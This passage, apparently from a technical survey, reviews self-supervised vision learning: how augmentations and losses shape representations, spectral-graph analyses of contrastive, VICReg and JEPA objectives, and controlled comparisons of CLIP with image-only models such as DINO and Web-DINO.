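If no single set of augmentations suits every task, a network could learn several invariances at once. *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (2020) proposes LooC, a method that gives one encoder several output spaces. One space is invariant to every augmentation, and each of the others is sensitive to one augmentation and invariant to the rest. In the colour space, for example, two copies of a photograph with the same colour shift form a positive pair, while copies with different shifts count as negatives. The encoder has to retain colour to distinguish the different shifts, so a probe could still separate the red flower from the blue one.

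A later paper, *InfoNCE* (2024), reports that the combined representation beat all the baselines tested on several tasks. *Leave-One-EquiVariant* (2024) applies the idea to music. *Soft Equivariance Regularization* instead trains for *equivariance*, where the representation changes predictably with the input. It leaves half of each batch uncropped, rotates those images by multiples of 90 degrees, and trains an intermediate feature map to rotate with them.

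### Whether augmentation matters more than the loss

Morningstar and colleagues argue that augmentation has driven progress in self-supervised vision more than new losses have. They trained six methods on ImageNet with increasingly varied augmentations, five times each. The table gives linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent. The first four methods use a ResNet-50 and the last two use a ViT-B. MoCo v2 and v3 are contrastive methods with a slowly updated second copy of the network, and SwAV matches the cluster assignments of an image's views. Multi-crop adds several small crops to the usual large ones.

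| Augmentations | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo v2 | SwAV | DINO | MoCo v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | 43.6 | 65.8 | 63.2 | 21.4 | 49.8 | 65.1 |
| Crop and colour | 65.4 | 69.6 | 69.2 | 67.2 | 58.5 | 68.1 |
| SimCLR's | 68.7 | 71.5 | 70.8 | 71.0 | 62.4 | 74.2 |
| BYOL's | 69.5 | 74.2 | 72.5 | 70.7 | 68.0 | 77.4 |
| Multi-crop | 71.2 | 74.3 | 74.1 | 74.6 | 78.0 | 75.9 |

Switching from SimCLR's augmentations to multi-crop raised accuracy by about 5 points on average. Adding a slowly updated copy of the network raised it by 1.8 points, and adding a predictor raised it by 0.3. With multi-crop, BYOL, MoCo v2 and SwAV scored within 0.5 points of one another despite their different losses.

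The 5-point average falls to 2.8 without DINO, which gained 15.6 points. Some methods also need particular components to work. BYOL collapsed to 0.1% accuracy without its predictor. The comparison shows that a few successful view-matching losses reach similar accuracy, but it leaves out masked prediction and JEPAs, so it doesn't show that the choice of objective hardly matters.

In *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. They trained DINOv2 on datasets of 1 to 142 million images. To separate the effect of invariance from the effect of more varied data, they included a setting in which all views of an image receive the same colour changes, which varies the training data without directly rewarding invariance to colour. Compared with changing each view's colours independently,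 using the same changes lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points when the model was trained on ImageNet, but by only 0.4 points when it was trained on the largest dataset.

Moutakanni and colleagues could also remove the colour changes and random resizing altogether. On the largest dataset, cropping and masking alone gave 83.4%, compared with 84.4% for full augmentation. Without DINOv2's masked-prediction loss, the figures were 82.1% and 84.0%. They conclude that augmentation helps mainly by enlarging the dataset, and that invariance is useful but not necessary.

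The two studies agree that augmentation helps when data are limited, but their results may differ for several reasons besides scale. Moutakanni and colleagues used two large and eight small crops in every setting, and Morningstar and colleagues found that multi-crop improved DINO by 10 points. Training settings also matter. DINOv2 trained on ImageNet with only cropping and resizing reached 49.6% with settings chosen for large datasets and 78.7% with settings chosen for ImageNet. Morningstar and colleagues changed the augmentations but kept each method's published settings, so some of the losses in their upper rows may reflect poor tuning.

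Even with more data, full augmentation gave the largest ViT an advantage of 1.5 points, compared with 0.6 points for the two smaller ones. Moutakanni and colleagues attribute this difference to larger models needing more data. They trained every model with crops, so all the models still learned to match different parts of a scene.

Cropping also works well in later tests on medical ultrasound and text. *The Efficacy of Semantics-Preserving Transformations in Self-Supervised Learning for Medical Ultrasound* (2025) compares crop-and-resize alone with a fuller set of augmentations on two lung-imaging tasks. Crop-and-resize alone reached an area under the ROC curve (where 1 is perfect) of 0.964 on one task and 0.874 on the other, while the fuller set reached 0.971 and 0.886. For text, *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training* (2025) finds that pairs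 made from different stretches of the same text give much better representations than pairs made by randomly switching off units in the network, with the rest of the training unchanged.

Models with similar ImageNet accuracy can differ in what information they discard. Moutakanni and colleagues compared two models trained on 14 million images and found that the average cosine similarity between representations of augmented copies of an image was 0.69 for the model trained with all augmentations and 0.56 for the one trained with crops alone. The crop-only model was better at recognising traffic signs (85.1% against 80.3%) and worse at recognising logos (76.9% against 80.1%). Its advantage on signs does not seem to come from keeping colour information, because a model trained with crops and random resizing, also without colour changes, scored only 76.3%.

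## When different self-supervised losses have the same solution

If augmentations largely determine which information a view-matching network loses, then networks trained with the same augmentations but different losses might arrive at the same representation. Several theorems support this idea for some losses under idealised conditions. They establish different kinds of equivalence:

- Two losses are *equal* if they differ only by a constant, whatever the network outputs. Their gradients are then the same, so training proceeds identically with either.
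- Two losses have *equal minimisers* if the same outputs, up to a rotation, make both as low as possible. Away from the minimum, their gradients can differ.
- Two losses give *equal representations after training* if networks trained with different losses are as similar as networks trained with the same loss from different initialisations.

Losses with the same minimiser can still produce different representations, because training may end far from the minimum. The theorems also apply to the output of the projection head, whereas researchers keep the encoder's representation from a few layers earlier.

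### Separating images or separating dimensions

SimCLR pushes apart the outputs for different images, while VICReg and Barlow Twins penalise correlations between different dimensions of the output. Garrido, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *On the Duality Between Contrastive and Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, show that these two penalties are closely related. Let $Z$ hold the outputs for a batch, with a row $z_i$ for each of $N$ images and a column $d_k$ for each of $M$ dimensions. Simple versions of the two penalties are

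$$L_{\text{img}} = \sum_{i \neq j} (z_i \cdot z_j)^2, \qquad L_{\text{dim}} = \sum_{k \neq l} (d_k \cdot d_l)^2.$$

The inner products between images are the entries of $ZZ^\top$, and those between dimensions are the entries of $Z^\top Z$. These two matrices have the same sum of squared entries, because moving a factor from the front of a product to the back does not change its trace:

$$\lVert ZZ^\top\rVert_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}(ZZ^\top ZZ^\top) = \mathrm{tr}(Z^\top ZZ^\top Z) = \lVert Z^\top Z\rVert_F^2.$$

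Each penalty leaves out the diagonal of its matrix, which holds the squared lengths of the rows or columns. Putting the diagonals back gives

$$L_{\text{img}} + \sum_i \lVert z_i\rVert^4 = L_{\text{dim}} + \sum_k \lVert d_k\rVert^4.$$

For example, take two images and two dimensions:

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad ZZ^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Z^\top Z = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

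The penalty on images is $1 + 1 = 2$ and the penalty on dimensions is $4 + 4 = 8$. Adding the squared diagonal entries to each penalty gives $2 + 26 = 28$ and $8 + 20 = 28$.

The penalties therefore differ only because of the row and column lengths. If every row has length 1 and all columns have the same length, the two extra sums are the constants $N$ and $N^2/M$, so the losses differ only by a constant.

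Most methods fix the lengths of only the rows, as SimCLR does, or only the columns, as Barlow Twins does. Garrido and colleagues checked how much this matters using 1,024 images and 8,192 dimensions. After they scaled every row to length 1, the sum over columns could range from 128 to about a million, but it was 128.2 for VICReg and 129.4 for SimCLR. When they scaled the columns instead, the sum over rows was about 1.3 times its minimum for VICReg and 1.7 times for SimCLR.

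SimCLR doesn't quite fit the identity, because InfoNCE uses exponentials of cosines instead of squares. InfoNCE rewards pushing the outputs for two unrelated images in opposite directions, while $L_{\text{img}}$ is lowest when they are perpendicular. But with unlimited negatives, the best outputs for InfoNCE spread evenly over a sphere, so the cosine between the outputs for two unrelated images averages zero. Replacing the cosines with their absolute values, which removes the reward for opposite directions, hardly changed SimCLR's accuracy on ImageNet (68.7%, against 68.6%). Garrido and colleagues relate BYOL and DINO to the two penalties only informally.

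### The graph of positive pairs

The duality concerns only the terms that spread the outputs out, so finding the solution of a whole loss also requires knowing which inputs the loss pulls together. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, represent this information as a graph whose points are all possible augmented images. The weight $w_{xx'}$ of the edge between $x$ and $x'$ is the probability of getting this pair by drawing a random photograph and augmenting it twice. Two crops of similar dogs may be connected through a chain of intermediate images, while a crop of a dog and a crop of a lorry almost never share an edge.

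HaoChen and colleagues train on the *spectral contrastive loss*,

$$L(f) = -2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)\cdot f(x^-))^2\big],$$

where $x$ and $x^+$ are a positive pair and $x^-$ is an augmented copy of an independently drawn photograph. To see what minimises it, let $w_x$ be the total weight of the edges at $x$, and let $\bar A$ be the matrix with entries $w_{xx'}/\sqrt{w_x w_{x'}}$. Collect the outputs into a matrix $F$ whose row for $x$ is $\sqrt{w_x}\,f(x)$. Then

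$$\lVert \bar A - FF^\top\rVert_F^2 = \text{const} - 2\sum_{x,x'} w_{xx'}\, f(x)\cdot f(x') + \sum_{x,x'} w_x w_{x'}\,(f(x)\cdot f(x'))^2.$$

The two sums on the right are the two terms of the loss, because $w_{xx'}$ is the probability of a positive pair and $w_x w_{x'}$ is the probability of an independent one. Minimising the loss is therefore the same as approximating $\bar A$ as closely as possible with $k$ dimensions. The Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem shows that the solution consists of the $k$ leading eigenvectors of $\bar A$, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. This solution is unique up to a rotation if the $k$-th eigenvalue is larger than the next one.

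For example, suppose that among the four images of a sitting or lying cat or dog, each image's positive partner is the same image 50% of the time, the same animal in the other pose 40% of the time, and the other animal in the same pose 10% of the time. The largest eigenvalue is 1, and its eigenvector has the same value for all four images. The next eigenvector separates cats from dogs and has the eigenvalue $0.5 + 0.4 - 0.1 = 0.8$. The eigenvector that separates the poses has the eigenvalue $0.5 - 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.2$. A network with two dimensions would therefore keep the class and lose the pose. If the 40% and the 10% were swapped, it would keep the pose instead.

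HaoChen and colleagues also bound the error of a linear probe on this solution. With $r$ classes and $k \ge 2r$ dimensions, the error is at most of the order of $\alpha/\rho^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The term $\alpha$ is the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve from a single augmented image. The term $\rho$ is the share of edge weight that leaves the least separate part when the graph is divided into $\lfloor k/2\rfloor$ parts that are as separate as possible. The bound is therefore low when augmentation rarely makes two classes indistinguishable and the graph has no more than about $k/2$ clusters.

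### Other losses on the same graph

In *Contrastive and Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Recover Global and Local Spectral Embedding Methods*, Balestriero and LeCun (2022) derive the best outputs for versions of VICReg, SimCLR and Barlow Twins on a given graph. For all three losses, these outputs give the most weight to the graph's leading eigenvectors, but the losses differ in how many eigenvectors are kept and how much variance each one gets.

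For VICReg, let $r$ be the weight on agreement between views divided by the weight on the variance and covariance terms. In the four-image example, an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\gamma$ gets variance $1 - r(1-\gamma)$, or zero if this is negative. The table compares the results with those of the spectral contrastive loss, assuming the representation has enough dimensions for every eigenvector. It leaves out the eigenvector that has the same value for every image.

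| What the eigenvector separates | Eigenvalue | Spectral contrastive loss | VICReg, $r = 0.5$ | VICReg, $r = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats from dogs | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Sitting from lying | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Sitting cat and lying dog from the other two | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

VICReg with $r = 2$ has a CKA of 0.97 with the spectral contrastive solution, but only 0.76 with VICReg at $r = 0.5$. Adjusting the weights within one loss can therefore change the solution more than switching to a different loss.

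Balestriero and LeCun find that SimCLR and Barlow Twins never use more dimensions than the graph has nonzero eigenvalues, but VICReg can use all its dimensions if $r$ is low. They suggest this helps when the positive pairs poorly match the eventual task, because VICReg then keeps information that the pairs do not support.

These results are for modified losses. The VICReg proof replaces the one-sided variance penalty with a squared one, and the SimCLR proof replaces cross-entropy with a squared difference between two tables of similarities. The change to SimCLR matters because the two versions fit different quantities. With no limit on the network, InfoNCE is lowest when the similarity of $x$ and $x'$ matches the logarithm of $w_{xx'}/(w_x w_{x'})$, up to a constant, while the spectral contrastive loss fits the ratio itself. Both quantities depend only on the graph, but a matrix and its entry-by-entry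 logarithm generally have different eigenvectors.

Alshammari, Hershey and colleagues (2025), in *I-Con*, cover a much wider range of methods with a single formula. For each item $i$, a target distribution $p(j \mid i)$ specifies which other items should be its neighbours, and the network's outputs define a second distribution $q(j \mid i)$. The loss is the average KL divergence between them:

$$L = \sum_i \sum_j p(j \mid i)\,\log\frac{p(j \mid i)}{q(j \mid i)}.$$

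In SimCLR, $p$ puts all its weight on the other copy of the same photograph, and $q$ is a softmax over similarities. Replacing the other copy with the matching caption gives CLIP, and replacing it with the correct class gives ordinary classification. Alshammari and colleagues fit more than 23 methods into this form, although VICReg fits only without its covariance term.

Losses that share a formula need not have the same minimisers. SimCLR and a classifier have different targets $p$, so the shared formula gives no reason to expect the same solution. The formula is more useful for transferring techniques between methods. Alshammari and colleagues used it to design a clustering loss, which they applied to the frozen features of a DINO ViT-B. The resulting clusters matched 64.8% of ImageNet labels, compared with 58.6% for the previous best method.

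### Masked reconstruction and JEPAs

Some JEPAs fit the graph account directly. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) study a JEPA that minimises the squared distance between the outputs for a positive pair while keeping the output dimensions uncorrelated, each with variance 1. They prove that its best outputs are the leading eigenvectors of the positive-pair graph, apart from the constant one, and use this in an argument about convergence between different types of data. The proof assumes that the network compares the two outputs directly, so it does not cover image JEPAs that use a learned predictor to estimate one output from the other.

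Masked autoencoders (MAEs) have no explicit positive pairs, but Zhang, Wang and Wang (2022) show in *How Mask Matters* that they implicitly align pairs created by the masking. Intuitively, the visible parts of two different photographs may go with nearly the same hidden part. The decoder then has to produce nearly the same pixels for both, which is easier if the encoder gives them similar representations. Zhang and colleagues also identify a risk of dimensional collapse in MAEs, as in contrastive learning. They add a term that spreads the representations out and report better results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

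This gives MAE a graph too, but a different one from SimCLR's. SimCLR joins two crops because they come from the same photograph, however different their pixels are, whereas MAE joins two visible parts because the pixels missing from them are alike. MAE's graph also changes with the mask. In *Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models*, Kong, Ma and colleagues (2023) model images as the product of hidden variables at several levels, from fine detail to overall meaning, and prove that, in this model, the share of masked patches and the patch size determine which of these variables MAE recovers.

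Predicting pixels and predicting representations also favor different features, as a linear example shows. Suppose each half of an image has a texture with variance 100 and a shape with variance 4. Texture has a correlation of 0.5 between the two halves, and shape has a correlation of 0.9. A network sees one half and can keep only one number.

If the network has to reconstruct the other half, keeping texture reduces the squared error by $0.5^2 \times 100 = 25$ and keeping shape reduces it by only $0.9^2 \times 4 = 3.24$, so it keeps texture. If a JEPA of the kind just described has to make its outputs for the two halves agree, it keeps shape, which has the higher correlation. Only the correlation matters because the output has variance 1 either way. The feature a JEPA keeps is not always the more useful one, however. It would keep a faint tint that is identical in both halves over either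 shape or texture, even if the tint were useless for every later task.

### The distance from a supervised loss

A contrastive loss pushes apart all pairs of different photographs, including two photographs of dogs. A supervised version could use class labels to leave out these same-class negative pairs. The difference between the two losses is easiest to calculate for a variant of InfoNCE that omits the positive pair from the denominator.

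For one image, let $S$ be the sum of $e^{\mathrm{sim}/\tau}$ over negatives of the same class, and $D$ the sum over negatives of other classes. The contrastive loss contains $\log(S + D)$ where the supervised version contains $\log D$, so it is higher by $\log(1 + S/D)$. Every cosine lies between −1 and 1. With $C$ equally common classes, the difference therefore satisfies

$$0 \le L_{\text{contrastive}} - L_{\text{supervised}} \le \log\left(1 + \frac{e^{2/\tau}}{C - 1}\right).$$

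At $\tau = 1$, the limit is 0.60 for ten classes and 0.007 for 1,000, because with many classes, same-class negatives are too rare to matter much. At $\tau = 0.15$, the limit for 1,000 classes is 6.4, which is too loose to be useful. That limit assumes the worst case, where images of one class coincide and images of different classes point in opposite directions. If the cosine is 0.5 within a class and 0 between classes, the difference is only about 0.03.

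Two networks can have almost equal losses and still have dissimilar representations, as with the nearly identical classifiers that Nielsen and colleagues constructed. The supervised version here also uses the same positive pairs as the contrastive one, so unlike other supervised contrastive losses, it does not pull together two different photographs of dogs.

### From the best solution to a trained network

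The graph that HaoChen and colleagues analyse contains every image that could occur. A graph built from an actual training set would have almost no edges between photographs, because two photographs almost never produce the same augmented image. Without those edges, the leading eigenvalues are tied and the solution is no longer unique. For example, suppose the training set is two photographs of cats and one of a dog, and the network has a single output that must have mean 0 and variance 1. Views of the same photograph agree perfectly if the network gives each photograph its own fixed number, and any three numbers with this mean and variance will do, so grouping one cat with the dog is as good a solution as grouping the two cats.

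Real networks usually do better than this, so something other than the loss must determine which solution they reach. It is most likely the architecture, since a network that can only compute fairly smooth functions of an image has to give similar images similar outputs. Balestriero and LeCun (2026) note that the class of functions a network can represent determines which augmented images effectively overlap. HaoChen and colleagues assume that this class contains at least one of the best solutions for the full graph. For a finite training set, they bound the remaining error in terms of the network's flexibility. Two architectures trained with the same loss on the same pairs could therefore learn different representations.

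Tuning can also hide an equivalence between losses. Garrido and colleagues tested theirs by training ResNet-50s on ImageNet for 100 passes over the data. They built two intermediate losses between VICReg and SimCLR. One replaces the squares in VICReg's covariance term with exponentials like those in InfoNCE, and the other also applies the variance and covariance terms to images instead of dimensions. With the same large projection head, VICReg and the two intermediate losses reached 68.1%, 68.0% and 67.9% accuracy, so switching from dimensions to images made almost no difference.

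SimCLR reached only 66.3% with its original settings, and nothing in the theory accounts for such a gap. A new temperature and learning rate raised it to 68.6%. Garrido and colleagues also found that popular implementations of SimCLR mistakenly divided the gradients by the number of processors, and that correcting this had a significant effect. After 1,000 passes, a variant of SimCLR reached 72.6% and VICReg 73.3%. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to the amount of compute needed to tune such long runs.

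Networks with equal accuracy can still have different representations, so Garrido and colleagues also used CKA to compare the trained encoders' representations. For each of the four losses, they used three networks whose projection heads had different output sizes. CKA was high throughout, and about as high between networks trained with different losses as between networks trained with the same loss.

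*Beyond Supervised vs. Unsupervised* (Gwilliam and Shrivastava, 2022) had found low CKA between self-supervised methods. Garrido and colleagues believe their results differ because the earlier comparison used models trained with different projection heads and augmentations, whereas they kept the augmentations the same. This fits the theory, since different augmentations produce a different graph and therefore a different solution. But they did not test the explanation, which would have required training one loss with several recipes. The four losses they compared are also unusually closely related, because two of them are intermediate steps between the other two.

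Shekhar and colleagues found that MoCo v3 and DINO learn closely matching representations, even though their losses and crops differ. This gives some support for extending the result to other view-matching methods. MAE's representations differ more from both, which also fits the graph account, since MAE learns from a different kind of pair.

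## Whether captions teach vision models something images alone do not

CLIP and SimCLR share the InfoNCE loss and differ mainly in their positive pairs. Testing whether captions teach a network features that images alone do not requires comparing models of the same architecture and size, trained on the same images with and without captions. The original models don't allow this comparison, because CLIP trained on 400 million captioned images and DINO only on ImageNet.

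### What a caption adds and omits

A caption gives the same name to scenes that look different. It usually says little about viewpoint, layout or the exact number of objects.

The graph of positive pairs shows what effect this could have. Take four images: a photograph and a drawing of a car crash, and a photograph and a drawing of a parked car. Suppose that an image's positive partner is a crop of the same image 85% of the time. The other 15% of the time, it is indistinguishable from a crop of the other image in the same style, for example because both show plain bodywork. Suppose also that crops of photographs never look like crops of drawings.

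If the representation has at least four dimensions, the embeddings that minimize the spectral contrastive loss have inner products equal to these proportions, up to a common factor. For the crash photograph, the proportions are 0.85 with itself, 0.15 with the photograph of the parked car, and 0 with both drawings. The network can tell a crash from a parked car in either style, but a linear probe trained to do so on photographs would be no better than chance on drawings, because nothing in the loss connects photographs with drawings.

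Captions can link a photograph of a car crash to a drawing of one, a connection missing from the images alone. If every image is captioned either "a car crash" or "a parked car", the photograph and the drawing have the same caption, so the best image encoder for matching images to captions gives them the same output. That encoder also discards the difference between photographs and drawings, because the captions don't include it.

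In this example, a model trained only on images has the information about crashes, but no single direction that represents them in both styles. A large enough collection of images might include realistic drawings and stylised photographs that link the two styles, so more varied data could partly replace captions.

### Features that respond across styles

Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, described single units in CLIP that respond to photographs, drawings and the written name of the same subject. More recent work looks for such features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of learned directions, only a few of which are active for any input. For an activation vector $x$, it computes

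$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f(x) + b_{\text{dec}},$$

and minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x)\rVert_1$. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards using few directions. Researchers treat each entry of $f(x)$ as a feature and interpret it by looking at the images that activate it most.

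Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained autoencoders with 24,576 features on the activations of CLIP and DINOv2 for ImageNet images. One CLIP feature responded to car accidents, crashed planes, cartoons of crashes and damaged metal. The closest DINOv2 feature did not respond reliably to all of these, and the images that activated it most were not crashes. Another CLIP feature responded to the Brazilian flag, views of Rio de Janeiro and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest DINOv2 feature also responded to the Brazilian images, but on ImageNet it responded most strongly to lamps.

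Stevens and colleagues conclude that language supervision leads to abstract concepts that purely visual training does not discover. Their examples fit the toy case above but are weak evidence for such a general claim. They found the features by manual inspection, and in these examples they started from a CLIP feature and looked for its counterpart in DINOv2. This kind of search tends to make the second model look deficient, because even two copies of CLIP trained from different initialisations might not have a perfect match for every feature. To support the claim, they would need to search in both directions, over many features, and include a pair of models trained with the same objective as a baseline. Some concepts also appear only in DINOv2.

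A model may also encode information about something without having a single feature for it. Stevens and colleagues report that DINOv2 represents the crash images with several features, such as one for crumpled metal, and a probe could combine these.

The labels are also uncertain, because a CLIP feature labelled "dog" may respond to the whole animal or only to fur, as Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) point out in *Beyond Semantics*. To separate the two, they crop an image twice, shifting the second crop by one patch, and measure how far the feature's activation moves within the shared region. Features tied to local content stay in place, while those that depend on the wider image tend to move. The crash feature's response to damaged metal could be partly local, but texture less easily explains its response to cartoons.

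Finally, CLIP and DINOv2 were trained on different images. DINOv2's 142 million images were selected to resemble standard vision benchmarks, and they may have included fewer crashes and national symbols than CLIP's. Karki and colleagues found that only CLIP linked photographs to printed class names. This is stronger evidence for an effect of captions, because their billion-parameter models were all trained on the same web images.

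### Captions compared with views of the same images

Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022) matched the training setups of CLIP and SimCLR more closely than earlier studies had in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*. Both models used a ResNet-50, the same images and SimCLR's augmentations. Some differences remained, such as CLIP's separate text encoder and smaller number of negatives. The researchers measured the average accuracy of linear probes on 12 other datasets.

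On COCO, a set of about 120,000 images with five carefully written captions each, CLIP reached 57.5% and SimCLR 56.0%. CLIP rose to 61.3% when it trained on a randomly chosen caption each time it saw an image, instead of always the same one. SimCLR already has this kind of variety because it draws new crops at every step.

The advantage depended on the captions. With 100,000 images from the photo-sharing site Flickr and their original titles, CLIP fell to 34.7%, while SimCLR reached 55.5%. Flickr titles often add context and leave out what is visible in the picture. Replacing them with captions from an image-captioning model raised CLIP to 54.8% on the same images. More data also helped CLIP, which reached 58.8% with 500,000 Flickr images and their original titles, against 55.4% for SimCLR.

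Much of what CLIP gained from good captions could come from object names. Santurkar and colleagues made artificial captions for COCO from its object labels. When these captions named every object and always used the same word for each kind of object, CLIP reached 59.2%, better than with one human-written caption per image. With five captions per image, however, CLIP scored about 2 points higher with human captions than with artificial ones, so human captions also contain something beyond object names.

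Santurkar and colleagues found that SimCLR gained little from more images, and concluded that a caption can be worth more than any number of images. Their experiments used one contrastive method and up to 2 million images. Later results with larger models and a different image-only objective do not support their conclusion as a general rule.

In a similar comparison, *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO, both with a ViT-B/16, for 20 passes over the same 10 million web images. The two models classified ImageNet almost equally well with a linear probe (65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO), but CLIP was far better at identifying car models (74.7% against 54.1%) and better at bird species (52.3% against 43.0%). One would expect this if captions often name the car model or bird species. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to fine-grained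 recognition in general, but DINO was slightly better at flowers (80.7% against 78.7%).

They also looked for pairs of images that were similar in one model (cosine above 0.8) but not in the other (below 0.5). Pairs similar only in CLIP tended to share a type of object or some printed text, while those similar only in DINO tended to share colours or style. For images of different letters and digits, the average cosine was 0.71 in CLIP and 0.88 in DINO, so CLIP separated the symbols more. DINO separated simple patterns slightly more, with an average of 0.48 against 0.50 in CLIP, but the difference is too small to show much.

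Liu and colleagues tested whether these differences matter in practice by connecting each encoder to a language model and training the combination to answer questions about images. CLIP scored 47.5% and DINO 40.0% on questions that require reading text in a picture, but they were within half a point of each other on general questions, reasoning, and documents and charts. With a different language model, CLIP's lead on text reading shrank from 7.5 points to 3.8, but it also led by 3.9 points on general questions. How much captions seem to help therefore depends partly on the language model the encoder is connected to.

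### Robustness comes mostly from the images

CLIP's accuracy falls less than that of ordinary classifiers when the test images change. On a re-collected version of the ImageNet test set, most ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 percentage points and CLIP about 6. This might be a sign that language leads to more general features.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested this explanation. More accurate models usually do better on changed images too, so they measured *effective robustness*,

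$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big),$$

where $\beta$ gives the accuracy on the shifted test set that one would expect from a model trained on ImageNet with the same ImageNet accuracy.

"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training images. It then compared a network trained on the images and text with CLIP's loss to one trained on the same images and class labels. Both networks showed roughly the same relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted test sets, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from the text encoder of OpenAI's CLIP raised accuracy but not effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted test sets beyond what ImageNet accuracy predicts.

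Changing the training images did affect robustness. CLIP trained on about 15 million Flickr images reached 37.9% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the shifted test sets. Fang and colleagues compared it with a network trained by SimCLR on the same images, then fine-tuned as a classifier on the 11% whose text contained exactly one ImageNet class name. This network reached 35.7% and 18.8%, with similar effective robustness. It had no text encoder, though its labels still came from captions. Captions seem to contribute to robustness mainly by making it possible to train on varied images without paying people to label them.

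This removes one argument for special features in CLIP, but not the others, since equally robust models can still organise images differently.

### Image-only training on two billion web images

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran the largest controlled comparison in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*. They trained two series of ViTs, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on 2 billion captioned images from MetaCLIP, an open dataset built to reproduce CLIP's. The Web-DINO series used the DINOv2 method on the images alone, and the other series used CLIP's method on the images and captions. Each model saw every image once.

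Fan and colleagues then froze each encoder, connected it to the language model Llama 3 8B through a small adapter, and trained the adapter and language model on the same questions about images for every encoder. They tested the resulting models on 16 benchmarks in four categories. The table shows the average across all 16, the average across the four on text and charts, and the score on one benchmark, MMVP, which tests visual details that CLIP tends to miss.

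| Parameters | Overall, Web-DINO | Overall, CLIP | Text and charts, Web-DINO | Text and charts, CLIP | MMVP, Web-DINO | MMVP, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 49.0 | 52.3 | 23.3 | 36.5 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| 2 billion | 50.8 | 53.0 | 26.8 | 36.1 | 38.0 | 37.3 |
| 3 billion | 51.7 | 53.2 | 28.3 | 36.8 | 42.7 | 35.3 |
| 5 billion | 52.8 | 52.5 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 44.7 | 39.3 |
| 7 billion | 53.9 | 53.0 | 31.4 | 35.3 | 48.0 | 39.3 |

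CLIP barely improved with size, while Web-DINO improved steadily and overtook it overall at 5 billion parameters. At 7 billion, Web-DINO still trailed CLIP by 4 points on text and charts. Training the largest Web-DINO on 8 billion images instead of 2 billion, counting repeats, raised its score on text and charts to 39.4 and closed the gap with a CLIP model of the same size.

The improvement with size depended on the training data. When Fan and colleagues trained Web-DINO on ImageNet instead, models from 1 to 5 billion parameters all scored about 46 overall.

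Web images often contain signs, labels and diagrams, so a network can learn to distinguish written words without being given transcriptions. To test whether this explains the gains, Fan and colleagues used a small vision-language model to select images with text, then trained 2-billion-parameter Web-DINO models on them. The number of images seen during training stayed at 2 billion. Keeping only the half of the images that contained any text raised the score on text and charts from 26.8 to 33.2. Keeping only the 1.3% with charts, tables or documents raised it to 40.4, above the 36.1 of CLIP trained on the full dataset.

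An encoder can therefore support reading without being trained on captions. Captions may still help, because CLIP was not trained on the selected images and might also have improved if it had been. Language also entered indirectly, through the model that selected the images and the language model that answered the questions. Because so much training follows the encoder, the test measures whether the information can be recovered, so a feature spread over many directions in Web-DINO could do as well as one that lies along a single direction in CLIP.

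Among image-only methods, masked autoencoders trained on the same 2 billion images scored higher than Web-DINO on text and charts at every size tested (32.7 against 30.2 at 5 billion parameters), but lower overall. This fits their objective, which rewards keeping fine detail, including the strokes of letters.

### Details that captions leave out

Captions may also cause a network to lose information. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) tested this with a new benchmark, MMVP, built from pairs of images that have similar CLIP representations but different DINOv2 representations. The researchers inspected each pair for a visible difference and wrote questions about it. A vision-language model scores only if it answers correctly for both images. All the models tested at the time, including GPT-4V, struggled with these simple questions.

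The method shows that CLIP can represent images almost identically when another encoder distinguishes them. It can't show that CLIP loses more information than DINOv2, because it selects only pairs that DINOv2 distinguishes. Liu and colleagues searched in both directions and found some pairs that only CLIP distinguished and others that only DINO did. They also observed that DINO was less sensitive than CLIP to changes of orientation, although captions rarely mention orientation. DINO's augmentations may explain this, since image-only methods often flip images at random.

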